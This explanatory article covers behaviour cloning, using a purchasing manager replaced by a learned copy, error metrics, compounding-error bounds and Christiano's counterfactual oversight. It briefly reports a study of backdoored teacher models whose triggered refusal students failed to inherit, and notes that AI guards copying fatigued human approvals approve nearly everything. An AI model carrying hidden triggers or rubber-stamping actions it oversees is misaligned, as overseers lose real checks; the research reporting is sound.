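# Replacing a human teacher with a model trained to imitate them: how far the copy differs and when the difference matters

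## What does it mean to replace a person in a loop with a model of that person?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to behave from records of how someone else behaved. Often that is a person doing a job within a working process, such as driving a vehicle, approving payments or marking essays. Once a model reproduces the person's decisions well enough, it can make them in the person's place. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists as an obvious benefit that nobody has to be available when a decision is made. The *teacher* (many papers say "expert" or "demonstrator") is the person whose decisions serve as the example, and the *copy* is the model that takes the person's place.

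Suppose a company's purchasing software proposes orders all day, such as forty office chairs from a known supplier, a year's contract with a new courier, or a rush order of spare parts at twice the usual price. A purchasing manager approves or blocks each order before it goes out. After two years, the company has a log of 48,000 requests, each with the manager's decision. Engineers train a model on the log and use it to approve or block orders instead of the manager, who moves to other work.

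The purchases form an *operating loop*, a repeated process in which each decision affects the situations that come next. Approving the chairs uses up budget, so the next request arrives against a smaller balance. Blocking the courier makes the software search for another one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a robot's operation as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting in which each action influences what the robot observes next. Reading postcodes on envelopes is different, because misreading one envelope has no effect on the next.

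A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each action. The manager has a policy, denoted π*, even if it has never been written down. For example, the manager might approve a rush order at double the price seven times in ten. The copy's policy is π̂. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in one run of the task. If the company counts each quarter as one run, H is 6,000.

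The simplest way to build the copy is *behaviour cloning*, which means ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of situation and teacher's action. The engineers treat the log as pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), where s is a request with everything on file about it and a is the manager's answer. They then adjust the model to minimise

−Σ log π̂(aᵢ | sᵢ).

The sum is zero when the model gives every recorded answer a probability of one, and it grows without limit as the probability of any recorded answer approaches zero. The log contains only the answers, so an approval given after ten minutes of doubt looks the same as one given at a glance. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish imitation from "knowledge distillation" on this basis. In distillation, one network learns from another's full set of probabilities, say 80% for a right turn and 20% for a left, while an imitator learns only from the driver's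 actual choice to turn right.

Training treats the requests as separate cases and does not account for the loop, and all the requests come from a period when the manager was in charge. Suppose the manager always blocked first orders from suppliers without a tax number. The log then contains no second order from any such supplier. If the copy lets one first order through, repeat orders, disputed invoices and renewal offers start to arrive, and the copy must rule on them with no examples to go by. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the copy meets in use. It can come from outside, when prices jump or the company enters a new market, but here the copy's own mistake caused it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, points out that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in the loop, because success depends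 on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that come up during execution.

### Acting, guarding and grading

A copy that *acts* chooses the moves itself. It steers the car or flies the plane, and its errors go straight into the world.

A copy can act as a *guard*, approving or blocking actions that another system proposes, as in the purchasing example. Its two kinds of error can differ greatly in their consequences. Wrongly blocking an order causes a delay, while wrongly approving one may lose the whole sum. Logs of guards' decisions also tend to be lopsided. Coding agents, programs that write and run software on a user's behalf, traditionally stop to ask permission before risky steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. A few months later, Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude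 Code actions* (2026) put the figure at 97%, and Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) found 97.1% in a week of sessions with a rival tool. A copy trained on such a log could agree with its teachers 97% of the time by approving every request, including the ones they refused.

People who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. A model that faithfully copies their inattentive approvals is still a poor safeguard. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes the general point that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can degrade performance.

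A copy that *grades* scores what another system has produced or done, and the score takes effect only through whoever uses it. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, gives the example of a phone that alerts its owner to a calendar event in the middle of a call. An evaluator studies the transcript, asks the owner how the interruption felt, and judges whether it was desirable. The phone learns from this judgment when to interrupt. A model of the evaluator could make millions of these judgments. Commercial systems have used experts' cases to grade for decades. Michie, in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, lists a Swedish credit-scoring system in daily use since 1989, which its builders derived from credit histories and cases supplied by experienced assessors.

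### Why anyone copies a person at all

The obvious alternative is to ask the teacher for the rule and program it. Ivan Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* describes what happened when two people tried this on themselves. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. They could push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and had to bring it to the middle of its track and keep it there for two seconds without dropping the pole. They saw only four moving bars on a screen and did not know what the bars stood for.

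Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to turn their skill into a computer program. They spent about a week writing many versions of several programs, but none could do the task. The last one brought the cart to the centre, but then the pole fell. Yet control theory has a one-line rule for this task: push in the direction given by the sign of a weighted sum of the four readings. The students reported that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably unaware of. They had also relied on how long a reading had been moving in one direction, which their programs could not take into account.

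One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later gave a learning program two recordings of his own performance, each covering ten seconds of simulated time, and obtained several working controllers. The comparison slightly favors the program, because by then Zalar knew that he was balancing a pole, had an animated picture to steer by, and took special care to demonstrate cleanly. He also had to choose the program's settings with some care. Still, Bratko reports that crane operators' instructions also never became a working controller.

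The difficulty extends beyond physical skills. Michie cites an attempt to question an expert loan officer, who happily discussed particular clients and how their loans turned out but was reluctant to generalise. A purchasing manager might well be the same. In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) call real-time control skills tacit, meaning that the people who have them cannot explicitly communicate them. They argue that a program can still construct rules from enough samples of what an expert saw and did.

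Bratko credits the phrase "behavioural cloning" to the British AI pioneer Donald Michie, whose *Knowledge, Learning and Machine Intelligence* (1993) describes "clones" recovered from traces of behaviour. The practice is older than the phrase. Michie dates an early success to 1969, when he and R. A. Chambers used a program that counted a person's choices in each region of a pole-balancing task and then applied the most common choice there. The program could outperform the person it copied.

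Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, applied the method to a flight simulator. According to Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded events. The researchers modelled each pilot separately, building one autopilot from each person's flights, because people fly the same plan differently. One pilot may hold altitude with the throttle, and another by pitching the nose up and down. Bain and Sammut also found that the clones were liable to fail entirely in situations outside the range of the training data.

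The best-known early copy of a driver is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version, from the end of the 1980s, on 1,200 computer-generated road images. Each image was paired with the steering direction that would bring the van to the centre of the road, so the network was not yet copying a person. In the later *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had a person drive for about five minutes at about four miles per hour while the network learned to predict the driver's steering from the camera image.

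Pomerleau recognised that a good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recording never shows how to get back there. He used software to make 14 further versions of each camera image, shifted sideways as if the van were off centre, and to correct the steering direction for each. The network went on to drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. He had anticipated distribution shift and corrected for it, in a case where the missing situations were easy to guess and simulate. The purchasing company has no comparable way to simulate the disputes that follow an order its manager would have blocked.

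### A person in the counterfactual loop

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took the idea of predicting a supervisor close to its limit in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on the website Arbital. He begins with three familiar arrangements: the system runs without supervision, or does what a human tells it, or runs while a human watches and may override it. He then adds a fourth. Applied to the purchasing software, it works like this:

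1. The software needs a ruling on an order. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a tiny probability; Christiano's figure is 0.001%, or once in 100,000 flips.
2. On heads, it sends the request and its context to the manager, who can take hours over the answer and may give it long after the order has gone out.
3. On tails, it consults nobody.
4. In both cases it predicts what the manager would eventually say if the coin had come up heads, and acts as though the manager had said it.

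So the prediction decides the order even when the coin lands heads. The manager's real answers give the predictor a definite target and data to learn from.

Christiano gives several reasons for predicting a person's judgement instead of asking for it every time. One person can oversee many machines at once, and a machine need not wait minutes or hours for a reply. Consulting the person only rarely also leaves them time to think, and Kumar quotes Christiano on spending several hours analysing a decision that a machine made in one second. The counterfactual loop therefore aims at the judgement a manager would reach after hours of study, rather than the quick decisions recorded in an ordinary log. Christiano's reason for keeping a person involved is close to Bratko's, since nobody can write down the full rule. For example, a system that buys any asset likely to be worth more tomorrow will eventually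 buy one that is frozen, or whose purchase is illegal or unethical.

The coin also helps with distribution shift. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains that flipping it amounts to labelling a random sample of live decisions, chosen after the system has made them. As long as the system cannot predict the flip, the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A later forum post on the same scheme, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, accepts that a system which never stops learning can eventually adjust to new circumstances, but warns that it might perform very badly in the meantime. At one flip in 100,000 and 6,000 requests a quarter, the purchasing manager would wait about four years on average for the first question. That rate therefore suits large fleets of machines with strong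 predictors. Christiano grants that systems with weak predictors may need to consult the human regularly.

Christiano argues that when the predictor is strong, any failure happens either because the predictor got the person wrong or because the person would have failed too. If the copy misses a forged invoice that the manager would have spotted, better prediction would fix this. If the forgery would have fooled the manager too, only a better-informed or more patient teacher would help. This distinction applies to individual decisions, but in a loop, a single wrong prediction can lead to requests that the manager would never have faced and might have handled no better than the copy.

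He makes the bolder claim that weak predictors will miss things a human would have caught but will not fail through having different preferences. The forum post questions this, because a rough prediction of a person might amount to a prediction of some human-like agent with other values. In practice, missing things and having different preferences are hard to tell apart. For example, a copy that consistently underestimates legal risk approves the same orders as a manager who does not care about the law.

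### How different, and does it matter?

Zalar's controller worked even though its pushes were a poor copy of his. He typically kept the force on the cart in one direction for five to eight time steps, while the controller reversed it almost as often as the simulator allowed, about five times as often as he did.

Michie describes the opposite case, from a pole-and-cart game in which the score depended mainly on how often the player moved the cart across the middle of the track. The copy kept the cart near the middle, as the expert had, and balanced the pole more steadily. But the expert's wobbles and corrections had carried the cart across the middle, so the steadier copy, which had not been given the goal of the game, scored badly.

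Anyone who replaces a person with a model of that person therefore has to ask how much the model differs from the person and whether the difference matters. Answering the first question does not settle the second.

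## How is the gap between copy and teacher measured, and which differences matter?

The company will want to know how good the copy is before the purchasing manager leaves the job. For the easiest check, engineers hold back 4,800 of the 48,000 requests in the log, train the model on the rest, and count how often its answers to the held-back requests differ from the manager's. If 48 differ, the *held-out error*, written ε, is 1%.

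*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the quantity that this count estimates as the probability that the copy's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the H steps of a run in which the teacher is acting. Because the teacher is acting, held-out error doesn't account for distribution shift, which makes it the weakest of the common measures.

The company could instead let the copy run for a month and ask the manager what they would have decided on each request. This measures the copy's error rate in the situations it encounters itself, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, distinguish from its error rate in the situations the teacher encounters. Asking takes up the manager's time, but a teacher that is itself a language model is easy to query. *ResOPD*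 (2026) tracks how improbable a student model's own outputs are under its teacher. In one run on mathematics problems, this figure fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 nats (a unit of information) per token, or word fragment.

Even when disagreements are counted in the right situations, the count gives a harmless one the same weight as a disastrous one. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a copy learning to drive near a cliff. Once the copy drives over the edge, the expert is easy to imitate, because the expert would just go straight from then on. In a run of 1,000 decisions, the copy could disagree with the expert once, by driving off the cliff, and agree on the other 999.

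### Comparing whole runs

Another approach compares the probabilities of entire runs. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the manager approves a double-price rush order with probability 0.7 and the copy with probability 0.8. For one order, the total variation is

½(|0.7 − 0.8| + |0.3 − 0.2|) = 0.1.

For two such orders, decided independently, the manager approves both with probability 0.49, only one with probability 0.42 and neither with probability 0.09. The copy's probabilities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, so the total variation rises to 0.15.

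*KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by how often the teacher does each thing. For one order it is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.028,

and for two independent orders it doubles to 0.056. It punishes omissions severely. A copy that approves every rush order has a total variation of only 0.3 from the manager, but an infinite KL divergence, because it gives no probability to refusals that the manager does make. The direction matters too: weighted by the copy's behaviour instead, the same divergence is only 0.36.

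Ross and Bagnell prove that the average of any bounded quantity can differ between two distributions by at most its range times the total variation between them. If the total variation between the copy's runs and the manager's is at most 0.02, the probability of any event can be at most two percentage points higher under the copy, even if nobody thought to check that event. If a quarter's results always fall within a range of $1 million, the copy's average result can be at most $20,000 a quarter worse than the manager's.

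Total variation quickly approaches its maximum of 1 over long runs, even if the copy rarely differs from the teacher. If the copy reliably treats one harmless request in 6,000 differently from a manager who always answers it the same way, any quarter's record is enough to tell them apart, so the total variation is 1.

Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible runs, so researchers compare the copy and the teacher indirectly. One way is to test whether a judge can tell them apart. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), a judge model tried to identify which of two responses came from the teacher. Its advantage fell from 0.158 to 0.081 after the student trained on the teacher's responses. A more capable judge might have done better, so such a test can reveal a difference but cannot rule one out.

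Similarity scores also need a control, such as the copy's similarity to an unrelated model. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) reports on a tool-using agent trained on runs by a Claude model. On one score, the agent's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to an unrelated model fell by 0.05. On another, its similarity to Claude rose by 0.23 and its similarity to the unrelated model rose by 0.20, so most of that increase was not specific to Claude.

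### Results and disasters

The company ultimately cares about results. The *outcome gap* is the average total reward lost by replacing the teacher, π*, with the copy, π̂. It equals J(π*) − J(π̂), where J(π) is the expected total reward from running policy π.

Suppose two copies each handle 6,000 requests a quarter. The first agrees with the manager on 99% of them. The other 60 are forged invoices averaging $5,000, which the copy pays and the manager would have blocked, so its outcome gap is $300,000. The second agrees on only 90%. Its 600 disagreements are all stationery orders that it blocks and the software resubmits the next day, at a cost of $10 each. Its outcome gap is therefore $6,000, a fiftieth of the first copy's, even though it disagrees with the manager ten times as often.

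Some rare events need to be measured separately because an average can hide the damage they do. Suppose a third copy catches small overcharges that the manager used to miss, worth $30,000 a quarter, but has a 1% chance each quarter of signing a contract that loses $2 million. On average, the company makes $10,000 more a quarter with the copy than with the manager. But if a $2 million loss would close the company, the chance of closure within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A year's trial would probably not reveal the problem, since about 96 in 100 such trials would end without the copy signing such a contract.

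An otherwise faithful copy can also lose rare behaviour. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teacher models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' sampled outputs learned broad abilities but little of the triggered refusal, while students trained on the teachers' full probabilities could learn substantially more of it. A purchasing log resembles the sampled outputs because it holds only the manager's choices. The copy could lose a rule that the manager applied twice a year, such as blocking payments to a bank account that changed that week, with hardly any effect on ε.

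### What a single disagreement costs

An exact formula connects disagreements to the outcome gap. Let Q*ₕ(s, a) be the total reward to expect from step h onwards if someone takes action a in situation s and the teacher makes every later decision. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σₕ E[Q*ₕ(s, π*(s)) − Q*ₕ(s, π̂(s))],

where the sum runs over the H steps and the average E is over the situations that the copy reaches at each step. This is the *performance difference identity*, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, call the policy difference lemma and credit to Kakade and Langford.

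The proof replaces the teacher with the copy one decision at a time. In the first run, the teacher makes every decision. In the second, the copy makes the first decision and the teacher makes the rest. In the third, the copy makes the first two, and so on until the copy makes them all. Each run differs from the one before only in who makes one decision. The resulting change in expected reward is one term of the sum, and these changes add up to the whole gap.

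In a two-step example, a supplier without a tax number sends a first order. The manager blocks it, then receives and approves a routine order worth $100. The copy approves the first order, gaining $50, and then receives a disputed invoice. The manager would contest this invoice at a cost of $100, but the copy pays it in full and loses $400. The manager's total is $100 and the copy's is −$350, a gap of $450.

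At the first step, the manager's action is worth $100. The copy's action is worth $50 minus the $100 the manager would then spend contesting the invoice, or −$50, so the difference is $150. At the second step, contesting the invoice costs $100 and paying it costs $400, a difference of $300. The two differences add up to $450.

The identity holds for any two policies, so we can swap the roles, averaging over the situations the manager reaches and assuming that the copy makes the later decisions. In the example, the manager and the copy then disagree only over the first order, and that disagreement accounts for the full $450. An engineer could see the disagreement in the log but could not work out its cost without knowing how the copy handles disputed invoices.

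The copy's disagreements with the teacher affect the sum only where their actions differ in value. A term is zero if the two agree or if their actions are worth the same, and negative if the copy's action is better.

Bratko's pole-balancing program did the task despite reversing its push far more often than Zalar. Its movements looked more like the textbook controller's than his. A slightly mistimed push does little harm in this task if the next one can correct it, so many patterns of pushing work about equally well. The difference in style would matter if each reversal wore out an expensive motor.

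Bratko also wanted to understand the skill, and the first program was little help with that. He built a second one from features that a person can see, such as which way the pole leans and whether it is rising or falling, and chose its remaining settings partly to match Zalar's recordings. Its movements closely resembled Zalar's. It was far from optimal, but it still worked very well when he changed the starting position or the properties of the cart and pole, whereas copies of this kind often fail under such changes. In this one case, resembling the teacher may have made the program more reliable outside the original task.

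### Recoverability

The identity also gives a measure of how forgiving a task is, called *recoverability* and written μ. It is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, so a small μ means a forgiving task. Foster and colleagues define it as the largest value of Q*ₕ(s, π*(s)) − Q*ₕ(s, a) over all situations, actions and steps, counting negative values as zero. In the two-step example, μ is $300, the extra cost of paying the disputed invoice.

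Each disagreement adds at most μ to the sum, so the outcome gap is at most μ times the expected number of disagreements in the copy's own runs. Ross and colleagues point out that μ stays small when the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps. A driver who takes the wheel after a swerve can recover on a wide, empty road, but on a cliff road it may already be too late. Because μ is a maximum, a single decision where a mistake does serious harm makes it large, even if the other 5,999 are trivial. Liu and colleagues argue that a small μ is often unrealistic where risks are high.

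The definition assumes that the manager steps in after the copy's first mistake, which will not happen once the manager has left. If the copy then mishandles the consequences, those further errors appear as separate terms in the sum.

Measuring directly how much each disagreement matters takes many runs. Ross and Bagnell interrupt the copy at a random moment, try an action, and let the expert finish the run to see what happens. Each run yields only one estimate, while asking the expert what they would have done yields a label at every step. This helps explain why people so often count disagreements instead.

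### Would the teacher agree with themselves?

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the company shows the manager the same double-price rush order twice, months apart. If the manager approves such orders seven times in ten, the two answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A copy that reproduces the manager's habits perfectly will also match 58% of the time. A copy that always approves will match 70% of the time, although it behaves less like the manager.

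A natural way to judge how often the copy disagrees with the teacher is to compare it with how often the teachers disagree with themselves on repeated cases. If a manager reverses 8% of their own decisions and the copy disagrees with 9%, most of the copy's apparent error is the manager's own inconsistency. If the manager reverses only 1%, the same 9% is a real difference. Bratko describes how the learned rules were heavily simplified to cope with small inconsistencies in Zalar's recordings.

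Neural networks offer a rough equivalent, since researchers can train the same teacher again and measure how much the second version differs from the first. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) did this in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, a study of more than 4,000 models. On photographs of house numbers, a network trained from the same starting weights but with the data in a different order disagreed with the original on 4.5% of test images. A student trained to imitate the original disagreed on 4.2%, as did a student whose "teacher" gave every answer equal probability and so conveyed nothing about the original.

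Imitation had a clearer effect on a harder image task, where the rerun disagreed with the teacher on 19.6% of images and the imitating student disagreed on 13.6%. But the extra agreement was mostly on images the teacher got wrong, so an agreement rate alone would count those copied mistakes as successes.

### Does a closer copy do a better job?

Much of the evidence on the gap between copy and teacher comes from knowledge distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. This is easier than learning to imitate a person from a log of their choices. In the image experiments, the copy's outputs also don't affect the inputs it sees later.

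*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), an influential early study, includes students with exactly the same design as their teachers. The task was therefore *realizable*, meaning that the copy can represent a policy equal to the teacher's. (If it cannot, the task is *misspecified*.) With a small network and handwritten digits, students came to agree with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. With a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, the student matched the teacher on only 78.95% of the images it was trained on. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised this to 83.3%.

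The student could match the teacher, but training didn't make it do so. When the student started from a blend containing at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, its agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100%.

Closer matching did not reliably improve accuracy either. When the teacher was a single network of the same design as the student, extra synthetic images made the student match its teacher more closely but made it less accurate on new photographs, because the student trained without them had been more accurate than the teacher. With a stronger teacher made of three networks, closeness and accuracy rose together, but only slightly. When the teacher combined several networks, the closest student always had the best-calibrated confidence.

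Stanton and colleagues also warn that a student and teacher agree partly because both are often right. If one model is right 95% of the time and an unrelated model is right 75% of the time, they must agree on at least 70% of cases. Students trained on a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

Later results on language models are mixed. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports that distillation improved the average performance of small models by up to 10%. But students that agreed more with their teachers tended to do worse on all six mathematics tests, although the trend was clear on only two. Size may explain part of this, since larger students agreed less with their teachers. The teacher's guidance still mattered. When the researchers added heavy noise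 to it, one student's score fell from 55.87% to 5.85%.

By contrast, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, the gain from distillation rose strongly with the student's similarity to the teacher. A student with few examples of its own has more to gain from a good teacher's answers. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a coding agent that learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs was only slightly more similar to its teacher when it succeeded than when it failed. Its successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared 19.3%.

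Other recent work looks for losses that average scores hide. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers should name the abilities a copy needs for its intended use and test each one in the situations where it matters. One of Wang's examples is Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*. The student models kept their ordinary accuracy, but under deliberate attack their performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers' did. *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks* reports that small edits, such as replacing a parameter's name with a synonym, made compressed models far more likely than the originals to misjudge whether two pieces of code were duplicates.

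In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried to repair student models, whose truthfulness and ethical judgement can decline while their general scores stay steady. In one set of experiments, the repairs improved a measure of ethical judgement by 5% to 9%, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by at most 1.56%. Anyone tracking only perplexity would hardly have noticed the repair, and could as easily have missed the original damage.

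## Why do small copying errors grow once the copy is acting?

When a copy acts, its mistakes can lead to situations the teacher never faced, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. The resulting growth in the gap between the copy's outcomes and the teacher's is called *compounding error*. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that compounding error can make the loss from behaviour cloning grow with the square of the horizon (the number of steps in the task).

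### From a small error rate to a large loss

Suppose each step of a run earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. The copy's error rate in the teacher's runs, averaged over the H steps, is ε. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Until its first disagreement, the copy does exactly what the teacher would do, so it meets only situations from the teacher's runs.
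2. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the copy's error rate at step t of the teacher's runs.
3. After that, held-out error gives no information about the copy. At worst, it earns nothing more while the teacher would have earned the full reward at every remaining step, a loss of at most H.
4. The expected loss is therefore at most H times the sum of the error rates εₜ. Their average is ε, so they add up to Hε, and the outcome gap is at most H × Hε = H²ε.

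One H counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can ruin.

A path with no way back comes close to this worst case. The copy earns one point for each step it takes along a narrow ledge. At every step it has a 0.1% chance of falling off, after which it cannot climb back and earns nothing. It earns the point for step t only if it has survived the first t steps, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵗ, so its expected loss is

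Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], with t running from 1 to H.

The copy loses about 4.9 points on average over 100 steps and about 368 over 1,000. If it lost only one point per mistake and could then carry on, it would lose an average of 0.1 points over 100 steps and 1 point over 1,000.

On the ledge, making the path ten times as long makes the total penalty 75 times as large. The increase is less than a hundredfold because a copy can fall only once, and 63% of runs on the longer path end in a fall. Held-out error is 0.1% in all four cases, so an engineer could not use the log to distinguish them. Foster and colleagues note that the classic bound can't be improved in general using ε alone.

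The outcome gap stays proportional to H if the teacher could recover from any single mistake with little loss (a small recoverability, μ) and the copy stays accurate in the situations it creates for itself. If the copy's error rate in those situations is also ε, the gap is at most μHε. Training on a log does not ensure this accuracy, but corrections from the teacher during training can help.

### Three regimes

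Behaviour cloning often works well in practice despite the H²ε bound. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains this by dividing problems into three regimes, based on whether the copy can represent the teacher's policy and whether the teacher's runs cover the situations the copy reaches.

If the problem is realizable, enough data reduces ε to zero, and no errors remain to compound. Spencer and colleagues found that the benchmarks then common in imitation-learning research were of this easy kind. Plain behaviour cloning solved them, so success on them showed little about how well a method would work on harder tasks, such as driving.

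In a misspecified problem, some error remains however much data the engineers collect. The copy might lack a sensor that the teacher had, or rely too heavily on its own previous action. The outcome gap is still limited if the teacher visited every situation that the copy reaches, even if only rarely. Let C be the largest factor by which any situation is more common under the copy than under the teacher. The copy's error rate in its own runs is then at most Cε, so the outcome gap is at most the smaller of μHCε and H²ε.

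For example, suppose the purchasing manager faced a disputed invoice once in 1,000 requests, and the copy's laxer approvals raise that to once in 100. If no other kind of request becomes more than ten times as common, C is 10. With H = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and μ = 1, the copy loses at most 10 points, while the general bound allows a loss of 1,000.

Spencer and colleagues call this the "Goldilocks" regime and propose using a simulator to remove the factor C. Engineers run the copy in the simulator, see which situations it reaches more often than the teacher did, and adjust the training to compensate. The teacher doesn't have to make any new decisions, but the engineers have to build a simulator that responds as the real world would.

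A misspecified copy enters the hard regime when it reaches situations that the teacher never did. C is then infinite, and in the worst case the copy cannot avoid a loss of order H²ε without further help from the teacher. The purchasing copy enters this regime when it first lets through an order from a supplier without a tax number.

### When longer runs need no extra demonstrations

Even when a model can represent the teacher's behavior exactly, it has to learn that behavior from limited data. Foster and colleagues worked out how many demonstrations such a model needs, and found that longer runs don't necessarily require more.

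Their bound uses three quantities. The number of complete runs that the teacher has recorded is n. Π is the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. (For neural networks, whose weights can take any value, a count of meaningfully different policies replaces |Π|.) R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, then with high probability the outcome gap is at most about

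R log|Π| / n.

If a run is scored only as a success or a failure, R is 1 and the horizon H does not appear in the formula. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the bound becomes H log|Π| / n, which grows in proportion to H instead of H².

A simplified version of the argument covers policies that never act at random. If a candidate policy has probability p of departing from the teacher somewhere in a run, the chance that it matches all n recorded runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−pn). With 1,700 recorded runs and a p of at least 1%, that chance is less than 1 in 24 million. Even among a million candidates, the probability that any such policy matches every recording is below 5%. So if the copy matches every recording, we can be 95% confident that it will follow the teacher throughout at least 99% of runs, earning the same reward. In the other 1%, it can lose at most R.

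This calculation doesn't depend on H. The copy has more chances to go wrong in a longer run, but each recording is also longer and so more likely to expose a wrong candidate. The H²ε bound still holds, and it is consistent with this result because ε shrinks as runs get longer. For example, a copy that makes one mistake in 1% of its teacher's 1,000-step runs has an ε of 0.00001, so its loss is at most 10 points by either calculation.

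The logarithmic loss used in behaviour cloning extends the argument to policies that assign probabilities to actions. Adding up the log-probabilities that the copy assigns to the teacher's actions over a run gives the log of the probability that the copy would have made all of those choices. Training therefore scores entire runs, even though it appears to treat each decision separately.

Teachers who act at random, such as a manager who approves double-price rush orders seven times in ten, are harder to copy. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a bound of H√(log|Π| / n) for them, so halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

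The size of the policy class, |Π|, can also make the bound depend on the horizon again. If the copy uses a separate rule for each step and chooses each rule from 1,000 candidates, there are 1,000ᴴ possible combinations. Then log|Π| is H log 1,000, and the bound grows with H² again. A copy avoids this by using one policy for all steps, as a neural network with fixed weights usually does.

The bound can be useless even with a lot of data. The purchasing company has 48,000 recorded decisions, but if each quarter is one run, it has only eight runs. With a million candidate policies, log|Π| / n is about 1.7, so the bound on the loss is larger than the total reward at stake.

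Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game Beamrider. They trained copies with the logarithmic loss, varying the number of demonstrations and the run length, and scaled the rewards to keep the total comparable. For a given number of demonstrations, longer runs did not widen the outcome gap in either task.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a contrasting case in which longer runs need vastly more data. At each step, the teacher's recorded action has probability η of being a random slip, and the copy should learn what the teacher would do without slips. Two policies that behave very differently without slips can look almost the same in the recordings. For runs of H steps, the paper's bound on how much of this difference the slips can hide grows like 1/(1 − η)ᴴ, which is also the average number of runs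 needed to record one without a slip. If the teacher slips 1% of the time, this is about 2.7 for runs of 100 steps and about 23,000 for runs of 1,000.

The paper proves that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this exponential growth. The setting is realistic for any teacher who gets tired. For example, if a manager sometimes clicks "approve" without reading the request, the log mixes considered decisions with careless ones and doesn't mark which are which.

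### Why continuous actions can be worse

The purchasing copy chooses between two answers, and a language model picks each token from a fixed list, but a driver can turn the wheel to any angle. If the teacher steers 3 degrees left and the copy steers 3.001, that counts as a disagreement under the measure used so far.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner comes within about 1/n of the right action after n examples but almost never matches it exactly. Its error rate ε is therefore 1, so the H²ε bound doesn't rule out the worst possible result. Rounding the angles to a fixed set of values would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could then compound.

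Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the distance between the copy's actions and the teacher's can be tiny when measured in the teacher's runs, while the copy's error in use grows exponentially with the number of steps, H. In their main result, the growth factor is 1.05ᴴ, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

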